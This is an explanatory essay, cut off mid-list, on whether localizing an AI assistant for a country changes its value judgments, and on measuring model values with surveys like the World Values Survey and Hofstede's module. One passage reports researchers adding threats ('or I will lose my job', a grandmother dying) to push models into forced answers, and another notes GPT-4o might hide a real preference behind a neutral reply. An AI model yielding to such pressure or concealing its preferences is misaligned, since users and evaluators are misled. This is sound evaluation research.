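# Whether cultural localization changes an AI assistant's values

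## What localization can change in an AI assistant

Localization means adapting a product to a country or culture. Software companies have done this for decades by translating menus, switching currencies and changing date formats. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT gives them more to adapt because people also ask it for advice, like whether to lend money to a brother or how to tell their parents about a divorce. It is hard to answer such questions without implying that some things matter more than others, and people disagree about which things matter more, both between and within countries.

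A *value judgment* is what an answer implies is right, permissible or more important on a matter where people disagree or could reasonably disagree. A company can give its assistant perfect Estonian and an Estonian name without deciding what value judgments it will make in Estonian. The assistant may keep giving the advice it would give a user in Ohio, or its advice may shift without anyone intending it. A fluent, courteous answer looks local in either case, so anyone who builds or judges such an assistant needs a way to tell a change of judgment from a change of presentation.

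### The layers

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which describes the company's approach to localization, lists local languages, accents, laws and "cultural norms and values" together in one sentence. But developers adapt an assistant to each of these by quite different means, and they can adapt it to any one without adapting it to the others.

Localization can first of all change the language or dialect an assistant uses, which is all that many countries want. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) describes a Hong Kong company, Votee AI, that built a model for Cantonese because schools, hospitals and the police there use Cantonese, while most AI development is in English and Mandarin. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat is building a model for Indonesian languages. Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has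 an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax built for it. The model's ability to use Arabic doesn't show whether it would make the judgments that people in Riyadh would make.

Localization can also change an assistant's etiquette, including forms of address, directness and how long an answer takes to reach its point. Some languages make etiquette unavoidable. Korean verbs take endings that mark respect for the listener, and anyone writing to one person in Estonian has to choose between a familiar and a polite "you". Localizers can also change the assistant's persona, which covers its name, voice, avatar and dress.

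Local facts and law are a separate layer of localization. In *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Ivo Visak, who heads Estonia's school AI programme, told Thian that an assistant that tells a teenager in distress to call 911 is no use in a country where the emergency number is 112. Such details clearly should change, but they make a change in values harder to detect, because facts alone can alter a recommendation. Suppose an assistant tells a worker in one country to take six months off to nurse a parent, and tells a worker in another country to hire a carer. If only the first country guarantees paid leave, the two answers may rest on the same view of what children owe their parents. A fair comparison therefore has to give both versions of the assistant the same facts.

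Value judgments are the last layer that localization can change. *Surface localization* changes language, etiquette, persona or appearance but leaves those judgments as they were. It is a respectable goal. OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT, for example, lets localization affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts.

### Two national services

Estonia has gone furthest in adapting a foreign model. Its national programme, AI Leap, gives upper secondary students a ChatGPT-based learning app adapted by OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu. According to a case study on Apolitical, a network for public servants, the app replies only in Estonian except in language lessons, keeps its answers short, and steers students who show signs of distress towards Estonian support services. When a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is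 for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the team continuously tests the app against them.

This localization already includes one deliberate value judgment by the Estonians, that a student should work towards an answer and not simply receive it. The 19 criteria would not show whether the app's other judgments differ from those of ordinary ChatGPT, because they concern tutoring, and neither would the randomised trial that the University of Tartu is running with Stanford University and OpenAI, which tracks learning, motivation, persistence and self-regulation. Yet situations that call for other judgments do come up. Visak told Thian that students treat AI tools rather like diaries and mix personal matters with their schoolwork.

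The Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu identified 12 risks in an assessment that AI Leap commissioned and has summarised on its website. One is "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign provider conveys values that conflict with the fundamental values of the Estonian state. Another is that the app is too weakly grounded in the Estonian curriculum and cultural context. The assessment presents these as possibilities and does not report that either has happened.

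Students got access in late January 2026. By March they had activated 7,700 accounts, and a little under half of those were in use each week. In May, OpenAI's *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries* (2026) said that its education product "reaches" more than 20,000 Estonian students. The pilot's two grades have roughly that many students, so the figure probably counts everyone who could use the app. In September, Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reported that the programme was moving into vocational schools. The reception has been lukewarm, with 182 respondents giving the student app an average rating of 3.07 out of 5, according to 박's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a later OpenAI report. Results on learning were still not available in November.

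South Korea has instead started with the model. Nearly 23 million South Koreans used ChatGPT in February 2026, according to market research cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026), and the government wants to reduce the country's reliance on foreign platforms. In July it invited bids for a free chatbot and public-service agent for every resident. *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the programme requires at least 50% domestic models and runs through 2030.

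Three groups of companies are building the "AI for All" services, and *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) describes their plans. Kakao will put its agent inside its messaging app, KakaoTalk, and use its own Kanana models together with LG's EXAONE. KT will combine a general agent with services for education, finance, shopping and public administration. SK Telecom will offer agents by phone call and text message for people who find apps difficult. The public cannot use any of these services yet. A trial was first planned for September, but the closed trial began on 16 October, according to 유 (2026) in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*. The launch is now set for 15 December, and the companies were making their final checks in early December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch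 Dec. 15* (2026).

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told reporters that what matters most is how easily people can reach the services, how often they use them and how much they help. Those are sensible aims for a public utility, but they don't determine how the services will answer someone who asks about a quarrel with a mother-in-law. Whether a Korean model gives a more Korean answer depends on how its developers made it.

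### Where an assistant's judgments come from

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, they train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the weights slightly after each error. In learning to predict well, the model picks up a great deal about what people write on duty, marriage and money, and the languages with the most text contribute the most. English and Mandarin have far more text than most other languages, so an answer in Cantonese may well draw on patterns from English.

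After this stage, a model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice. The second stage makes it an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The model is therefore shaped by those people's tastes and the instructions they work under. In another method, developers write down how the model should behave and train it to conform. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, while OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and says it trains its models to follow it.

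The last influence comes after training. Whoever runs a service can put a text called the *system prompt* before every conversation, and the model reads it along with the user's message. It may contain a name, a manner of speaking, a list of local helplines or an instruction such as "answer as a person from Japan". AI Leap's team adjusts these instructions in response to what users report.

A little notation shows what each sort of localization touches. Write θ for the weights, s for the system prompt, x for the user's message and y for the answer. The assistant draws its answer from a probability distribution

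p_θ(y | s, x),

that is, the weights determine how likely each possible answer is, given the prompt and the message. A written persona changes s. A user who switches from English to Korean changes x. Further training changes θ, and a switch to another model, as in the Korean project, replaces θ altogether. A new avatar changes nothing in the formula if the picture appears only on the user's screen, and the same goes for a voice when a separate program reads out the finished text. A drawing of a man in a hanbok may affect how people take the advice, or what they dare to ask, but it cannot affect the answer to a given question if it never reaches the model.

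A new system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can still change the values users see in the answers, because the output depends on the input as well as the weights. A model that has learned from many kinds of writers can produce many kinds of answers, and a line about Japan may make some of them more likely. Because the weights are fixed, removing the line and starting a new conversation returns the assistant to its *default position*, the stance it takes when the prompt gives no cultural information. Finding out how far a given prompt moves the answers requires experiments.

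### Four possible results

Suppose a 30-year-old woman tells an assistant that a hospital in another city has offered her a job she has wanted for years. Her widowed father is healthy but lonely, and he has asked her not to go. She asks the assistant what she should do. Suppose also that the assistant would by default say she should take the job, while most people surveyed in her country would put the father first. A company then localizes the assistant for that country. Here are four invented answers the localized assistant might give her, all in her language.

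> *Nothing changes:* "Take the post. You have worked towards it for years and your father is in good health. Call him often, and visit when you can."

> If only the framing changes, the assistant might say, "It does you credit that you think of your father, and his loneliness deserves weight. I would suggest sitting down with him before you reply to the hospital and showing him how often you will be home. After that, I would respectfully encourage you to accept."

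> When asked to imitate, the model writes, "In our country a daughter does not leave her father on his own. Decline the post. There will be others."

> *Values adapt:* "I would stay for now. Your father would have nobody at home, and that is worse than a delay in your career. You could ask the hospital whether it can hold the post, or look for a similar one nearby."

The second answer is the warmest, and many readers would pick it as the most local, but it gives the same advice as the first. The two answers share a *stance*, the position that an answer supports. They differ in *framing*: tone, directness, politeness and the order of the considerations.

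The third answer takes a different stance, but only because the company had put "answer as a person from this country would" into the system prompt. Without that line the assistant tells her to take the post, as before, so this is *imitation*. The fourth case is *value adaptation*, because nobody has asked the assistant to speak for anyone, and it gives similar advice when the question concerns a son or when the woman wants help with a letter to the hospital and never asks for an opinion.

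Notice that the third and fourth answers recommend the same thing. The "in our country" gives the third away here, but an imitating model could easily leave those words out, and then no amount of staring at the two answers would separate them. The difference lies in what the assistant says under other conditions, so it takes a whole set of answers to show it. (Nor is the fourth result automatically the best one. The woman may belong to the minority who would go.)

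In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) examined whether a model reasons within a culture or only translates a dominant outlook into local expressions. They had one of Google's Gemini models complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." for five concepts, with prompts that named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country. They collected 20 metaphors for each combination, 600 in all and all in English, and measured how similar the metaphors were in meaning. For death, the metaphors generated without a named country were closer to the American set than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. For family there was no significant difference, and for success the metaphors generated without a named country were closer to the Japanese set than to the American one.

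Chang and colleagues conclude that models often express a dominant framework in local terms. Their most striking result points to a different conclusion. Of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 used the same image, a clay pot that breaks so that the air inside rejoins the sky.

That image is an Indian idea, from the Hindu philosophical school of Advaita Vedanta. The problem is its repetition, which looks more like a stock reply to the word "India" than a translated American idea. Every Indian metaphor answered a prompt that named India, so the experiment cannot show whether any effect lasts beyond the request. Metaphors also don't recommend anything, so these results are weak evidence about the advice an assistant would give on fathers and hospitals.

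### When a change counts as genuine

Some will object that even the fourth answer is not genuine, because a language model does not value anything. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such systems have beliefs or values, let alone feelings. If "genuine" means heartfelt, no test of an assistant's answers will show whether they are genuine, and a company cannot delay releasing a product until philosophers agree.

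Altered weights do not show that a change is genuine either. A developer can train a model to play a national character whenever a prompt calls for it, which alters the weights but leaves the model's default position unchanged.

A more workable sense of "values" is dispositions, meaning what the assistant would recommend across a wide range of circumstances. People already talk about institutions this way. A lawyer can say that a court leans towards tenants, and support the claim with a few hundred rulings, without any view on what the court feels. An assistant can lean towards parents in the same sense, and anyone can check this by asking it enough questions.

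Localization should move the assistant's advice towards the views of the population. Suppose 70% of the population would tell the woman to stay, and the assistant recommends staying in 20 out of 100 trials before localization (these numbers are also invented). A change to 60 would be in the right direction, unlike a change to 5. A change to 100 would also end up nearer to 70, but the assistant would have acquired a stereotype of the country, because it would leave out the 30% who would tell her to go.

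The change should also hold across wordings and tasks. If the advice reverses when the woman writes "dad" instead of "father", or lists the hospital's offer second, the first result was partly luck. Tasks matter just as much, because an assistant may give one view when asked for an opinion and act on another when it drafts the letter.

Cultural adaptation should persist when nobody has asked the assistant to play a part; otherwise it is imitation. It should also change what the assistant recommends. Adding sentences about the father's feelings does not count if the assistant still advises the woman to pack.

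| Result | Does the recommendation change? | Towards the population's values? | Across wordings and tasks? | Without a role-play request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | No | – | – | – |
| Only framing changes | No | – | – | – |
| Imitation | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| Value adaptation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Real assistants will not always match a row in the table. One might change its recommendations about parents but not about money, or change them in a direction that nobody in the country would recognise.

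One case blurs the distinction between the last two rows. A company may permanently keep "answer as a person from this country would" in its system prompt, where users never see it. By the criteria this is imitation, since removing the line removes the effect. But while the line stays in place, the woman gets the advice to stay every time she asks, so the distinction hardly matters to her. It does matter to the company, which can undo the change by deleting one sentence and can just as easily lose it the next time the prompt is rewritten. It also matters to outside testers, because if they examine the model without the company's prompt, they will be measuring an assistant that no user in the country meets.

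## Measuring an assistant's values against those of a population

To claim that an assistant has moved towards a country's values, researchers have to measure the values of both. Nearly all of them take the country's values from surveys that social scientists designed for people, then ask the model the same questions. This is cheap and produces numbers that anyone can check. But the method has the same weaknesses as the surveys, and it adds some new ones because a language model does not answer a questionnaire the way a person does.

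### The surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) has run in seven waves since 1981. The latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and territories, with a target of 1,200 respondents in each, or 1,000 where the population is under two million. Respondents answer questions such as how important family is in their lives and whether employers should favour natives over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The WVS defines a country's population as all adults who have lived there in a private household for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. This definition includes recent immigrants but excludes prisoners and emigrants. Fieldwork methods also vary by country. In New Zealand, the survey was sent by post, and the organisers expected too many older respondents and too few younger ones.

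The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten indicators from this survey to map countries by their values. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. The indicators are happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, views on homosexuality, views on abortion, and two indices, one of "post-materialism" (roughly, caring more about free speech than about prices and order) and one of personal autonomy. Factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together, reduces the ten indicators to two scores for each respondent. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores.

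Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, put a model on the same map by asking it the ten questions, computing its two scores, PC1 and PC2, and rescaling them:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38  and  y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.

In their reconstruction, the two scores account for 39% of the variation among individual respondents, whereas Inglehart and Welzel's axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries. The map is therefore much better at distinguishing countries, such as Sweden and Egypt, than people within one country. It also includes nothing about widowed fathers, so an assistant's family advice could change completely without changing its position on the map.

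A different yardstick, the Values Survey Module (VSM), comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared IBM employees across countries around 1970. It has 24 questions, four for each of six dimensions: individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power), masculinity (a preference for achievement and material reward), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. The score for individualism, for example, is

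35 × (m₄ − m₁ + m₉ − m₆) + a constant,

where the m's are average answers, from 1 for "of utmost importance" to 5 for very little. They concern job security (m₄), time for private life (m₁), a job that family and friends respect (m₉) and interesting work (m₆). Published country scores run from roughly 0 to 100, so a model that moves one step on one question moves 35 points.

The VSM works badly even with people. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, gave three of its six scales to 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. If a scale measures one thing, answers to its four questions should rise and fall together from country to country, and Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of this, should reach about 0.7. They found 0.31 for indulgence, 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance. Their country scores correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.28) with the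 published ones. So a model whose VSM answers don't match a country's published score has failed a test that people in that country might also fail. Hofstede also insisted on matched samples, people alike in everything but nationality, and it is unclear which people would match a chatbot.

Most recent studies use the WVS directly or through GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions assembled at Anthropic. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the collection, which has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the WVS and 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, it lists the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. Many of the Pew questions are about politics, media and technology, so a tester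 interested in family or money has to choose questions carefully.

### What a country average hides

If half of a country answers 1 and the other half answers 4, the average is 2.5, the same as in a country where everyone answers near the middle. GlobalOpinionQA avoids this by recording the share of people who chose each answer, but as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge, treating each country as a single unit still hides who disagrees with whom. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh go further in *Taming Cultural Fractals*, arguing that nationality is a poor stand-in for culture. They want developers to aim at something narrower, such as Indonesian business culture or Vietnamese family dynamics.

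In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore a questionnaire on ten basic values. The average gap was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. The four cultures are neighbours, and the gap between cultures would presumably be larger in a comparison of Norway with Nigeria. Still, a company localizing for South Korea may find that its users' age matters nearly as much as their country.

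Yao and colleagues also tested whether the questionnaire predicts what people prioritize in a concrete situation. It predicted the order of two values correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because they used a language model to sort people's stated priorities into the ten values, which adds noise. Priorities also changed with the topic. People ranked conformity above self-direction on questions of law and rights, but far below it on personal life choices. A match on survey questions is therefore weak evidence about what an assistant will tell the woman with the hospital offer, so its answer to her question has to be tested separately.

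### From answers to a distance

A tester first chooses questions, and those on which all countries agree are useless. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, cut 259 World Values Survey questions to 144 by dropping those that have an objective answer or call for personal experience. The tester should choose questions from the human data alone. Keeping only those on which the assistant's first answers were furthest from the target country's would create an apparent improvement even without localization, because some of those answers were far off by chance and will tend to be closer when the questions are asked again.

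The tester then asks each question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, repeats it many times, and records the share of each answer. If the model's output probabilities are available, the tester can read the likelihood of each option directly, as Durmus and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues instead asked each model to state percentages for the options, for example 31% for the first and 4% for the second.

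Refusals should be reported separately. If an assistant declines 90 times out of 100 and agrees in eight of the remaining ten, saying that it agrees 80% of the time is badly misleading, because the figure describes only ten answers. A localized version that declines less often may also appear to have different values when only its willingness to answer has changed. The problem is large in practice. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) had GPT-4o write texts such as editorials and blog posts on 72 survey questions. They could not assign 29% to 40% of the texts to either side, depending on the country whose view they had requested, and they dropped those texts before computing the match.

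There are three common ways to compare the remaining answers with a country's. Let aᵢ be the share of the assistant's answers that agree with statement i, and cᵢ the share of the country's respondents who agree. *Correlation* measures whether the assistant is high where the country is high and low where it is low:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²],

where ā and c̄ are the averages over all statements. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the overall level, so an assistant that is 30 points too high on everything still gets a perfect 1. *Euclidean distance* is ordinary straight-line distance, with one dimension for each statement:

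d = √Σ(aᵢ − cᵢ)².

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares the whole spread of answers to a single question. If the assistant chooses option k with probability pₖ and the country with probability qₖ, and mₖ is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ).

It is 0 when the two spreads are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It ignores the order of the options, so "agree" is as far from "strongly agree" as from "strongly disagree". Liu et al. and Bravansky et al. use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for order by counting how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move for the two spreads to match.

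The choice of measure can determine the result. In this invented example, a company asks its assistant whether it agrees with four statements, 100 times each, before and after localization. The numbers show the percentage of answers that agree.

| Statement | Target country | Assistant before | Assistant after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grown child should put a parent's wishes before a career | 70 | 30 | 100 |
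| People should lend money to a relative who asks | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| Neighbours should settle disputes out of court | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Nobody should contradict a boss in public | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The assistant moved √(70² + 70²), or about 99 points. Its distance from the country was √(40² + 30²) = 50 before localization and √(30² + 40²) = 50 afterwards, because it moved past the country to the other side.

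The correlation has risen from 0.49 to 0.86, which a company could report as good news. But the average Jensen–Shannon divergence has worsened from 0.05 to 0.08. The gap on the first statement shrank from 40 points to 30, but the assistant now gives only the stereotyped answer, which the divergence penalises heavily. The same set of answers has therefore improved, stayed the same or got worse, depending on the formula. To assess localization, testers should first compare the distance to the country before and after, then use the divergence to check for stereotypes. They should commit to both measures before seeing any results.

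A small distance between an assistant's scores and a country's can also mislead. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that the models' scores for all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, while the human scores were markedly different. Such a model will seem to match any country whose own scores are near the middle. It is therefore useful to compare a localized assistant with a baseline that always gives the average answer of all countries. If the baseline is as close to Korea as the localized assistant is, the assistant's closeness is not evidence of specifically Korean values.

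### How a false shift arises

An assistant's answers often change for reasons unrelated to culture, but everything above assumes that they would have stayed the same without localization.

Chance is the simplest source of apparent shifts in values. If an assistant agrees with a statement half the time, the standard error of its share over n answers is √(0.25/n), which is 16 percentage points for ten answers and 5 for a hundred. The difference between two batches of ten has a standard error of 22 points, so two batches from the same unchanged assistant will quite often look like a modest shift in values. Some researchers avoid this by setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, so that it always or almost always gives its most likely answer. But then a model that leans 51 to 49 looks the same as one that leans 99 to 1, and a trivial change that tips it to 49 to 51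 looks like a complete reversal.

A model's answers to a values questionnaire can change when the question is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave two models the Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. They asked for the models' views in ten nearly identical ways, at temperature zero. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 14. When the question told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That difference is larger than the one between the test makers' placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

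The Political Compass has no neutral option, and ten of the twelve earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed forced models to pick a side. When not forced to choose, none of the ten models they tested gave a usable answer to every statement, and four gave none at all. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 and argued both sides in 63. The researchers then added threats, telling the models to choose "or I will lose my job" and, in the last version, that a grandmother would die as well. GPT-4 still mostly declined, while GPT-3.5 usually complied. A forced answer may only show how a model responds to instructions that no user would give.

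The format also changes the content of the answers. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to take a clear stance in a blog post, an opinion piece or some other ordinary text. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in these texts on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had made them more likely to agree.

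Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, extended the criticism to culture. They gave five then-leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with data from 15 countries. They changed only whether the options ran from most to least or from least to most, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option. The resulting shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between the 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore matter more than the difference between typical countries. If a company tests its default assistant with "agree" at the top and its localized one with "agree" at the bottom, any difference it finds may come from the order of the options rather than from localization.

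In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, using forced-choice questions, that this model values lives in some countries above those in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options without a midpoint. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons among 11 countries. The model may have been trained to give the neutral answer despite having a real preference, and the experiment can't settle that. But any report of the forced ranking should also mention the neutral answers.

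Translation may also change a question slightly. The word a translator picks for "obey" can be harsher than the English, and "strongly agree" can be a bigger commitment in one language than in another. The WVS has its own translations, which its respondents saw. The VSM's translations are less dependable, because the official download page, Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013*, offers versions that other researchers sent in and nobody checked for quality before posting.

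### Are the answers stable enough to use?

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, however, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that large models were about as consistent as people, or more so. They gave several models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in four languages, and gave the American topics to 165 people. They compared answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple choice and free writing, and between translations. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and about 0.46 is a complete reversal, the average for related questions was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3, an open model from Meta.

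The studies may disagree partly because their methods differ. For multiple-choice questions, Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities behind the answers, so a drop from 51% to 49% counted as a tiny change. The Röttger and Khan studies mostly used temperature zero, where the same drop would change the answer. Model size also matters, and the Mistral model in the earlier study was small.

There is also evidence that the direction of an assistant's political leaning stays the same across tests even when its measured strength changes. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on this ground, citing work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on a variety of questionnaires. Röttger's data fit this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. A survey is therefore probably enough for a tester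 who only wants to know which way an assistant leans.

Testing localization means measuring the difference between two versions of an assistant, which may well be smaller than the effect of rewording a question. Moore and colleagues' results are less reassuring here than their headline finding suggests, because the models they tested were least consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. Value judgments concern matters on which people disagree, so the models' answers are least reliable on the topics most important to a test of localization.

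### Controls

Most of these problems are easy to address. The tester can ask every question in about ten wordings, list the options in both orders, offer a neutral answer and count refusals separately. With 40 questions and ten repetitions of each version, this makes 40 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 8,000 short answers for each assistant. Averaging over the versions cancels some of the noise, and the spread between them shows how much remains. If the localized assistant differs from the default by 12 points but rewording alone moves either of them by 15, the tester has no shift to report. A shift in the same direction under nearly every wording is much stronger evidence than a large shift that depends on two wordings.

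A placebo is just as important, because any new system prompt may change a model's preferences. In one of Khan and colleagues' experiments, models judged pairs of job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist against collectivist. Changing only the role given to the model, from hiring manager to career coach or job applicant, changed its preferences on several dimensions. A study should therefore compare the localized assistant with a third version whose prompt has the same length and style but no cultural content, such as a persona with a name and a cheerful manner but no country. Only a shift beyond the one the placebo produces can count as an effect of the localization.

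Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the analysis in advance, as many social scientists do, and inviting others to try to refute the result. They found that a country's or a model's scores on one or two of Hofstede's dimensions are almost no help in predicting how it groups with others on all six. A company that has tested its assistant only on questions about parents therefore shouldn't announce that the assistant has Korean values. Röttger and colleagues draw the same conclusion more generally, advising testers to use tasks that resemble what users do and to make claims only about the settings they tested.

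### Where assistants stand by default

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues made the first large comparison between a model's answers and those of people in different countries. They asked one of Anthropic's models the GlobalOpinionQA questions in English, without naming a country. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model was trained mostly on English text, and the people who gave feedback during its training were mainly North Americans.

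The model's answers were closest to those of Americans, but still not very close. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians choose it. The model favored the answer most Americans choose but gave almost no weight to the minority's answer, as the invented assistant did with parents and careers. The model that Greco and colleagues tested without a persona fell in the secular, self-expression quarter of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

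Liu and colleagues have since made a much wider comparison, covering eight models, 144 WVS questions and 66 countries. Their score is 1 minus the scaled Wasserstein distance, so 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5, the newest model tested but since superseded, had the highest average, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.89 with Chile, but only 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar. On a question with four options, a score of 0.90 means being off by about a third of a step, and 0.79 means being off by nearly two thirds.

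These scores look high partly because countries resemble one another on many questions. Liu and colleagues therefore compared how well DeepSeek-R1 and the average answer of all the countries matched each country. The average matched most countries better than the model did, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. Even Chile, which had seemed so close to the model, was closer to the average. The model matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich countries better.

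Liu and colleagues shuffled the options and changed the examples in the prompt, and for every model the pattern of scores across countries hardly changed (correlations of 0.97 or more). That supports the pattern, though individual answers could still have changed. A more serious limitation is that they asked models for percentages. A model that replies "31% strongly agree, 4% agree" may be estimating what people think, and it wouldn't necessarily give advice in those proportions. The results show whose opinions a model's percentages resemble, but they don't directly show what stance it would take with a user.

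With that reservation, all eight models matched Germany better than they matched China when asked in English and without a persona, even though three of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two from DeepSeek, were made in China. This result should interest any government that is paying for its own model.

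## Testing whether the language changes the judgments

Liu and colleagues put their questions to the models in English, but most people in China will write to an assistant in Chinese. Users outside the English-speaking countries switch languages themselves, whether or not a company has localized the assistant. If the language changes the assistant's judgments, an assistant that nobody has adapted already gives people in different countries different advice. A company that later adds a persona would have to measure the persona's effect against the unadapted assistant's answers in the users' language, not its answers in English.

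### Changing the language and nothing else

The woman with the hospital offer could ask her question in English or in Korean. To test whether the language alone changes the advice, a tester has to keep everything else the same, including the model version, the system prompt, the settings and the facts of the case. Neither version of the question names a country, and the Korean one shouldn't mention Busan if the English one says "another city". The woman also shouldn't be Emma in one and Min-ji in the other, because names and places suggest a nationality too.

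Translation is harder to control. Even the official translations of the WVS sometimes differ in meaning. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, noticed this in a question on whether casual sex is justifiable. The German version is about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version is about sex outside marriage. An assistant that condemns casual sex more strongly in Arabic than in English may be answering a different question. One common check is to have a second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translate the text back into English. Native speakers should also check whether the translated question sounds natural.

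Translating a prompt also rewords it, so the tester needs several wordings in each language. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) recommends dozens of samples and more than one measure of agreement.

Refusals need special care because refusal rates can differ widely between languages. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 to answer survey questions from a human's perspective, it gave a usable answer 91% of the time in English and 36% in Farsi. Comparing only the usable answers would mean comparing answers to different sets of questions.

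If the assistant writes free text, a judge also has to rate its stance in both languages. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had people label 250 English and 250 Chinese texts, then chose a language model as the judge that did about equally well in the two languages (F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error, of 0.81 and 0.80). Without that check, a judge that rates Chinese praise as stronger than equivalent English praise would make the assistant's stance appear to change with the language when it doesn't.

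### Ten models in eleven languages

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the effect of changing the language with the effect of explicitly asking for a country's view. They took 24 questions from the Values Survey Module (VSM) and 39 from the World Values Survey (WVS) and asked them in eleven languages, each standing for one country, such as Arabic for Egypt, Hindi for India and Portuguese for Brazil. They used official translations where these existed and had native speakers correct machine translations of the rest. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, answered every prompt 12 times, each time in a new conversation. The experiments ran in late 2024 and April 2025, so all ten models are now old.

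Each question came in four versions, which makes 332,640 answers. The version without any instruction about perspective produced a muddle. GPT-4 sometimes called leisure very important and sometimes not at all important, explaining in the second case that an AI doesn't need leisure. The researchers left these answers out of their main analysis and relied on three other versions:

- the local language, with "reply from the perspective of a human"
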